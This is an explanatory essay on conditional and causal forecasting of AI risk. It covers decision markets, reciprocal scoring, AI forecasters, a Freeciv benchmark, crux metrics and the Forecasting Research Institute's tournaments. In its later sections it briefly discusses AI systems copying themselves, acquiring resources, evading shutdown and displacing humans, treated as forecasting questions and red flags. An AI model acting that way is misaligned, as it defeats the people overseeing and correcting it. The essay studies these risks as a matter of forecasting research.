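Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. Real cases have many relevant variables, and ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations. Asking people to forecast all of these would be absurd, but an AI system could do it at a somewhat higher cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he doesn't know of any studies of how well it works.

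This method fails if forecasters leave out a variable that matters, and it can fail if they include the wrong one. Suppose a pause would work partly by calming the rivalry between companies. If forecasters compare worlds that have the same level of rivalry *after* the pause, they will miss that benefit, so they should use the level before anyone decides whether to pause. Scoring also gets harder, because at most one of the 1,024 combinations will happen. Even with only four combinations, the one with a pause under intense rivalry has a 5% chance of occurring.

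### Leaving some decisions to chance

Hanson thinks the problem arises only when the decision-maker knows something that traders don't. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he suggests letting insiders trade and telling traders when a decision is imminent. This would work in the rivalry example. If everyone could see that rivalry was intense when the government was about to decide, the prices would be 15 and 20 cents, and the difference would be the true effect of a pause in that situation. But governments often make decisions based on secret intelligence, and it would be hard to let officials bet on it.

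Dynomight argues that this problem remains even if decision-makers promise to do whatever the market favours, so that no hidden information can affect the choice. The argument uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

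Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should be willing to pay more for a contract on coin B. Suppose the trader buys a B contract for 80 cents, and other traders then find out which kind of coin B is. If it always lands heads, its price rises, the organizer flips it, and the trader makes 20 cents. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organizer doesn't flip it, and the trader gets a refund. If the coins were policies, traders would bid more for the risky policy than for the reliable one, because they would get their money back if the risky one turned out to look bad.

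A commenter on the post objected that this works only for bids too small to affect the decision. If a trader's own bid might cause the organizer to flip coin B, the trader can no longer count on a refund. On this view, prices for options that will probably lose can be badly wrong, but the market might still select the best option. Dynomight replied that traders would almost always learn *something* from the closing price, so they still would not bid what they believed. The distortion might be small in practice. Dynomight guessed that it would add less than 10 cents to the price for a coin with a 40% chance of heads.

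*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes how traders can profit from lying. A manager will hire whichever of two developers the market considers more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts A at 60% and B at 80%, but an expert knows that the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert tells the truth, the manager hires B and cancels the market on A, so the expert earns nothing for the correction. The expert does better by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A, pays the expert for improving the forecast about A, and cancels the market on B, so the false forecast about B is never tested.

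Their solution is to leave some of the decision to chance. Every option must have some probability of being selected, and the organizer divides each score by the probability of the selected option. If the manager has a 1% chance of hiring B, scores in B's market count 1% of the time but are multiplied by 100. The expert's expected reward is then the same as in two ordinary markets, so the expert has no reason to lie. Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring method can guarantee honesty if any option has no chance of being selected. Two experts who differ only about that option must expect the same payments, so no payment can give each of them a reason to report their own view.

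In Hanson's version, a government would roll two dice and, if both showed a one, flip a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders would bet on what happens if the dice show two ones and the coin favours the change. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on rivalry between AI companies or anyone's private motives, the prices would be causal forecasts. However, the bets would stand only once in 72 times. To give traders the same expected reward as an ordinary market, the organizer would have to multiply the payments by 72. Chen and colleagues show that the most the organizer could have to pay grows without limit as the probability of choosing an option approaches zero.

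Few governments would let a coin flip decide whether to pause AI development, even if there were only a 1 in 36 chance of using it. Hanson calls the flaw minor in the title of one of his replies to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, and that seems about right for smaller decisions that come up often. For example, a regulator that can't audit every AI model at once could choose the first ones by lottery, and forecasts about those audits would then estimate their causal effects.

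### Asking the causal question directly

Karger and colleagues take a simpler approach and ask forecasters what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else staying the same for the moment. Forecasters can then concentrate on the policy's effects without considering what political circumstances would lead to it.

Comparing the risk under a policy with the overall risk understates the policy's effect, because the overall risk already includes the chance that the policy happens anyway. In the rivalry example, the overall risk is 11.5%, which includes a 30% chance of a pause. The risk with an immediate pause is 9%, which is 2.5 points lower, but the full effect of the pause is 3 points. Karger and colleagues mention this problem and suggest also asking what would happen without the policy.

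Nobody can observe both the world where a question's condition is met and the world where it isn't, so nobody can score the answers in the usual way. Karger and colleagues instead split forecasters with good track records into two groups that don't communicate, and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

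Karger and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first, which used questions with checkable answers, people given reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those given ordinary accuracy scores, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. In the second, groups of superforecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The groups' estimates converged, and the researchers think the resulting ranking holds up well in hindsight.

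Forecasters could try to game the method. If everyone expects lazy answers, a lazy answer scores best. Someone with private information might also leave it out because the other group won't know it. Karger and colleagues reply that withholding information is unlikely to help when the groups are large. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

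Shared mistakes are a more serious problem in forecasts about AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but it did. Two groups predicting each other's answers to that question would have agreed closely and earned excellent scores.

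### AI systems as conditional forecasters

AI forecasters could make conditional questions much cheaper to answer. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says these forecasters are usually leading general-purpose models with added software that guides them through a long research process. He asked one whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

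People can ask AI forecasters about any condition they like, because there are no bets to refund if the condition isn't met. But if a pause in AI development never happens, an AI's forecast of what would have followed it is as hard to check as a person's.

Alexander wrote that by November 2026, AI systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what they were being asked. The researchers he spoke to expected their understanding to improve gradually rather than all at once. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person. They were working on a new benchmark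 that should give a clearer answer within a few months.

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* says its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. For choices that a customer controls, such as how much to fund a project, the company recommends a separate tool that forecasts what would happen if someone deliberately chose each option. It is right to separate the two, but the guide offers no evidence of how accurate either tool is. Nearly equal forecasts in the two branches also don't rule out a causal effect, although FutureSearch tells customers that they mean the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. A pause that lowers the risk but mostly happens in dangerous times could produce the same number in both branches.

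### Replaying history in Freeciv

To test causal forecasts properly, researchers need to see what would have happened otherwise. The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called FOCUS to test people's forecasts of how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, which, unlike real history, can be rerun.

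*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight each other. A forecaster reads a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions about later ones. In one game, the Komi civilization had 19 cities at turn 60, and the forecaster had to predict whether it would have more than 25 at turn 240. The game then continues, and the researchers can score the answer at once.

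The design separates three kinds of forecast:

| Forecast | How researchers find the answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, P(Y) | Continue the game unchanged |
| Conditional, P(Y\|X) | Look at many games and see how often Y happens in those where X happened by itself |
| Causal, P(Y\|do(X)) | Copy a saved game, make X happen, and play on |

In the pilot tests of causal forecasting, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. They compared each model's forecasts with and without information about the change. For all nine models, the forecasts made with this information were closer on average to what happened in the altered game. The improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

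A further test with Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a meaningless condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". Probably either it responded badly or the switch made the game much harder to predict.

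The release doesn't yet include the conditional forecasts in the middle row, so we can't yet tell whether models confuse them with causal ones. Suppose civilizations in Freeciv tend to become republics when they are already rich and peaceful. Republics would then do well for the same reason pauses look effective in the rivalry example. A model that distinguished conditional from causal forecasts would predict a smaller benefit when the researchers impose a republic than when a civilization chooses one.

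A civilization may also do better in the altered game by chance. To account for this, Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same position many times with different random events, which nobody can do for a real government's decision. If Komi passed 25 cities in 430 of 1,000 replays as a republic and in 380 of 1,000 without the change, researchers could estimate the effect at 5 percentage points and compare a model's forecast with that estimate.

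It is uncertain how much the results will apply outside the game, because Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer opponents follow simple programs. There is also no good human comparison yet. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Alexander suggests that even if the real world is harder to forecast, the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar to the gap in the game. That seems optimistic for AI policy. A Freeciv report lists each civilization's treasury, army and technologies, while a forecaster judging a pause may not know how close a rival company is to superintelligence or why a government has decided to act.

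## Finding the question that would narrow a disagreement

A conditional question is useful in a dispute only if its condition is a crux, meaning one that could change somebody's mind. Most conditions are not cruxes. People often look for cruxes in conversation, and the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to search for them through interviews and measure how good they are.

### Double crux

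Double crux is a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, taught at its workshops in the 2010s. Two people who disagree each ask what would change their own mind, then look for one claim that would change both their minds.

For example, Maya thinks governments should ban companies from publishing the weights of their most capable AI models, and Tom disagrees. Her main reason is that anyone with these files can run a copy of the model, so amateurs could use it to make biological weapons. She would stop supporting the ban if the models turned out to help amateurs no more than a library does, and Tom says he would support it if they turned out to help a lot. Instead of arguing about the ban, they can now look for evidence of how much the models help, such as a trial that gives some amateurs a model and others only a search engine. If they also disagree about what the trial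 would find, they can ask each other why and look for a crux of that disagreement.

Tom might instead object mainly because a ban would give a few companies too much power. The trial could then change Maya's mind but not his, and they would have to look for another question.

In double crux, a crux is something that would reverse a person's position. This works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to ban something, but less well for forecasts, because a single finding will rarely move someone from a 20% chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. People can also choose a crux that will almost certainly never happen. Nearly everyone would worry more about AI if it killed a million people next year, but two people who both consider that very unlikely can't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

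### Value of information

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues rated possible cruxes by their value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. VOI depends on how much each possible answer would change the forecast and how likely that answer is.

To measure a change from an old forecast q to a new forecast p, they use a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 10:

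KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If p is the correct probability, KL(p, q) is the expected gain in log score from reporting p instead of q. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

Let U be the event in dispute, here an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and let c be the crux. Then

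VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

The most informative question anyone could ask is U itself, as if an oracle could reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. Its value of information is

−P(U) log P(U) − P(not U) log P(not U)

which is known as the entropy of U and measures how uncertain the person is. "Percent of max" is a question's VOI divided by this maximum. A score of 5% means that the person expects the answer to remove a twentieth of their uncertainty.

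Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scale with two participants, one concerned about AI and one sceptical, who each consider a crux with a 20% chance of happening.

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected shift, in percentage points | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
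| Maximum possible VOI | 0.2442 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of max | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The expected shift is easier to picture than the official metric, which doesn't include it. The concerned participant has a 20% chance of moving down by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up by 4.7, so the average movement is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points. For the sceptic it is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59 ≈ 0.95 points.

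The concerned participant expects to move eight times as many percentage points as the sceptic. But the sceptic started out nearly certain, so the smaller movement removes almost twice as large a share of the sceptic's uncertainty. These questions are also good by the study's standards, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose the numbers to match the score that the median member of each group gave to their own best question.

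A low forecast limits how much someone can expect to learn. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Ezra Karger gave an example in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. The sceptics said their forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. But they gave this only about a 1% chance, so their expected shift was less than 0.02 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth watching for but have a low value of information.

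### How interviews produce a conditional tree

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by 2030, were at least 10% likely, and would greatly raise that estimate. Each interviewee chose the best event, made it more specific, and estimated the probability again, assuming the event had happened.

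They then did the same for 2050 and 2070, building on the earlier events, so each interview produced a series of increasingly strong warning signs. People who expected AI to advance quickly could choose earlier dates. When someone started with a very high estimate, interviewers sometimes asked which events would lower it.

A conditional tree is a diagram of such a sequence, splitting at each event into one branch where it happens and one where it doesn't. Every branch ends in its own probability of extinction. Two warning signs may carry much the same information, so scores for single questions aren't enough to fill in a tree. The researchers therefore asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions.

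Most of the experts' suggestions were too vague to score. One expert's suggestion was the development of advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware. The question writers turned this into the question of whether Joe Carlsmith, the researcher whose definition the expert was using, would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such an AI existed. They also adjusted thresholds so that the answers wouldn't be too predictable, and ended up with 75 questions.

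Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts, and rankings from colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a few questions for a slower survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters eventually rated 13 questions from the interviews and 10 of the most popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

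| Question | Origin | Average percent of max |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people, with a global response that experts consider ineffective? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely, or using their money or the internet? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
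| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence? | Platforms | 0.28% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among questions with later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

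The method probably finds better questions, but the "nine times" figure is unreliable. The two highest scores each depend heavily on one superforecaster with a strong opinion. The comparison with the platforms is also uneven, because their users mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The superforecasters who made the comparison put the risk of extinction at only 0.25% on average, so the comparison shows what would inform sceptics.

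Eleven worried experts, each of whom rated a few of the questions, gave quite different answers. On average, they rated a platform question about whether machines would match human intelligence at 4.19%, third among the 13 questions in their survey, while the superforecasters rated it at 0.14%. The experts' highest-rated question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The superforecasters rated it at 0.37%. A "yes" would make the experts more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the superforecasters took it as a sign that nobody would have built AGI of any kind.

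### Convergent and divergent cruxes

A question that is very informative to one side, or even to both, may therefore do nothing to bring them together. To measure that, Rosenberg and colleagues use the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how far the answer to a question should narrow or widen the gap between two people's forecasts. They define the disagreement between forecasts a and b as

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

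This is what each person would gain in expected log score by switching to the other's forecast, if the other were right. Then

VOD = D now − [w × (D if c happens) + (1 − w) × (D if c doesn't happen)]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. Its odds are the geometric mean of their odds. If one person gives the crux 50% (odds of 1) and the other gives it 10% (odds of 1/9), the geometric mean is 1/3, so w is 25%.

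A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, because the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. A question with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, because they should expect to disagree more. Percent of max is the VOD divided by the present disagreement, so 100% would mean the answer is sure to end the disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect convergent crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would say less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. The question scores 99.3% of the maximum.

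Compare this with the concerned participant and the sceptic in the earlier table, and imagine that both were considering the same crux. Their forecasts are 24 points apart now. They would be 2.8 points apart if the crux happened and 29.3 points apart if it didn't. Both give it a 20% chance, so the expected gap is

0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29 ≈ 24 points

which is exactly where they started. The official metric makes the question a divergent crux, at about −30% of the maximum, because in the likelier case the concerned forecast goes from 25 times the sceptic's to 72 times.

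This holds in general. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction, because the possible new forecasts have to average out to the present one. If two people give the crux the same probability, they must also expect the gap between their forecasts to be, on average, at least as large as it is now. A question can therefore be a convergent crux only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. The best candidates are events whose implications they agree on but whose likelihood they dispute.

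Even so, a question that leaves the expected gap unchanged can lead to agreement on policy. If a pause in AI development is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 2%, the concerned participant supports one now and the sceptic doesn't. If the crux event happened, their forecasts would be 6.2% and 3.37%, and both would support a pause.

### What these measures miss

Both metrics rely on people predicting how they would change their minds. Nobody knows yet how accurate those predictions are, because the earliest questions have a 2030 deadline. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants for new forecasts then and comparing them with what they said they would think. Members of the public can make similar predictions in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs the question about extinction with four of the most informative indicators.

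Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, someone who expects AI to be dangerous might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless lab result that technically counts. They would then be giving forecasts for different conditions, and part of the difference between their numbers would be a false disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues raise this as one reason their questions explained so little of the disagreement, with the best one closing only about 5% of the gap.

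People's conditional forecasts can also imply a higher overall risk than the one they stated. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made this mistake at first, so the survey asked them to revise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the forecast if the crux happened, and worked out the other one:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c))/(1 − P(c))

For the concerned participant in the table, this gives (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%)/0.8 ≈ 29.7%. The participant should hold this estimate if the crux doesn't happen, but many people wouldn't become more worried just because a deadline passed without good news.

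Sometimes people break a problem down so differently that they struggle to find a shared question. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests borrowing the structure of the other person's model and filling in your own probabilities. If Jane thinks a catastrophe requires AI to become very capable, acquire bad goals and defeat every attempt to stop it, a critic can assign a probability to each step and see which steps they disagree on.

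Neither metric can identify a crux in a dispute about values, because both measure only changes in forecasts. The two people in the earlier example both put the risk of extinction at 5% but disagreed about a pause because only one of them counted future generations. Their disagreement D is zero, so no forecasting question could be a crux for them.

Two people may fail to find a crux even when their dispute is about facts, because they asked the wrong questions or because the evidence that would settle it is decades away. A quicker test is to ask each person which policy they would support if they accepted all of the other's forecasts. If Tom would still oppose the ban on publishing model weights after accepting everything Maya expects to happen, they should talk about how much safety would justify giving a few companies more power.

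## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The measures of crux quality come from a larger effort by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk, and whether they would agree more if they debated it. The institute ran a tournament with 169 participants in 2022 and a project in 2023 in which 22 people with opposing views worked on the question for eight weeks, but most of the disagreement remained after both.

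### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters must wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and it's hard to find short-term events that help much in predicting the long-term outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore rewarded people for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

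According to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages between June and October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the tournament tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

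The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

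The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants were methodically updating on evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, the paper reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

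Someone who is very worried and overestimates how worried other people are will see more agreement than there is, which is the opposite of a false disagreement.

Some of the gap arose because the forecasts were not conditional on AGI arriving. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI, so their low overall forecast partly reflected doubt that AGI would come in time. But quadrupling 0.38% gives only about 1.5%, half the experts' unconditional forecast. Despite the eightfold difference in their extinction forecasts, both groups made AI a priority for additional resources.

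Some participants blamed the format for the deadlock. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the question.

The experts may also have been atypical. Commenters on the same announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

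The wording of the questions may matter even more. When the researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds (one in so many) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute guessed that the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for a gap like the one between 3% and 0.38%.

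### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened with AI. The first three rows are benchmarks, on which AI scored much higher than the forecasters had expected.

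| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In 2022 the superforecasters had predicted the first Olympiad gold for 2035 and the experts for 2030.

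The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on these slower-moving climate technologies.

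Across all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no significant correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so the comparison does not support either side.

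The errors about AI should still matter to some forecasters. Those who put the risk of extinction low because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it. Those who think even very capable AI is unlikely to kill everyone have much less reason to, because the surprise was how quickly capabilities improved.

### The 2023 collaboration

The institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views jointly design the questions or tests meant to settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The search for them began with recommendations from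 staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The dispute was over whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could make this century decisive, and most attended question sessions with people who work on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators occasionally stepped in when the tone became combative. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 into questions for forecasts of about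 ten minutes each, and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
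| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

By the end, the forecast of the most worried sceptic (2%) was very close to that of the least worried member of the other group (2.4%). The sceptics' highest final forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, though in conversation all of them might have said "very unlikely".

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that policymakers or the public were responding better than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which sounds more like the result of an argument.

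Someone can halve their forecast of AI risk because they expect society to respond better, without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is. Suppose they put the risk at 70% if society responds badly and 10% if it responds well. If they raise their estimate of the chance of a good response from one in six to two in three, their overall forecast falls from 60% to 30%, though both conditional forecasts stay the same. A sceptic who saw only the drop to 30% might think the debate had persuaded them that AI is less dangerous.

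### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have really engaged with each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, expect different things after that, or see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

After the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander and others suspected that the disagreement came from unfamiliarity with the arguments. To check, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the 2023 project for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups mostly gave the same lists. The sceptics' arguments were that extinction takes many steps, any of which could fail, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory is a poor substitute for real examples of dangerous AI. The concerned participants argued that nobody knows how to align AI, that progress is fast,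 that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and that competition makes companies careless.

The lists didn't match perfectly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out one of the other side's points, that *survival* also requires many things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant who made this point. The sceptics were much more likely to list precaution among the best arguments for concern. One of them wrote that since we don't know what AGI could do, we should plan "for the absolute worst". This is a normative claim, which someone could accept completely without changing their forecast of 0.1%. Some of the sceptics may have taken the other side's argument about what will happen as an argument about what to do.

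Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the first explanation, which seems fair. Four of the 22 participants were dissatisfied with the other group, and some complained of being misunderstood. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in their interview that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 did not. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and the concerned participants typically spent far fewer than 50.

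### Waiting for 2030

Karger was most disappointed to give up the second explanation, because if the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, they would only have to wait to find out who was right.

The best convergent crux was whether, before 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations, while years of AI improvement without these abilities would reassure the concerned group. Yet for the median pair of opponents, the answer would shrink the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 in expectation.

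Several popular topics hardly mattered to either side, including whether American economic growth would average more than 4% until 2030, whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself, and whether the government would require tests before companies release a model. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about progress in alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, so research that settled one group's doubts would often not change the other group's views.

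Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if they trust those peers to do so only for good reasons, but it doesn't tell us what those reasons would be.

Participants generally gave conditional forecasts, not causal ones. One concerned participant would have lowered their forecast to about 25% after a year of at least 15% economic growth, because such growth would mean that AGI had arrived and humanity had survived the year.

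The researchers didn't ask how people would update if several cruxes were resolved together, for example if AI both learned to evade shutdown and swung an election. Two or three such surprises might close much more than 5% of the gap.

As of late 2026, the METR question will remain open for more than three years. AI systems can do far more by themselves than GPT-4 could in spring 2023, so a "yes" should now look more likely. But working alone on a long task is different from surviving an organized attempt to shut the system down. People could also disagree about the exact criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, apparently discussing this question, pointed out that one requirement would be much harder than the others for a model built to run on specialized hardware. A team of human engineers would normally do the work that requirement involves.

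### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation had more support. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and have at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

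The typical sceptic expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all mental work for centuries without taking over. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many less common tasks would still require people. Karger thinks the two sides may also have imagined quite different systems when they read the same definition.

The groups came closest to agreeing when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, a 50% fall in population because of misaligned AI, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

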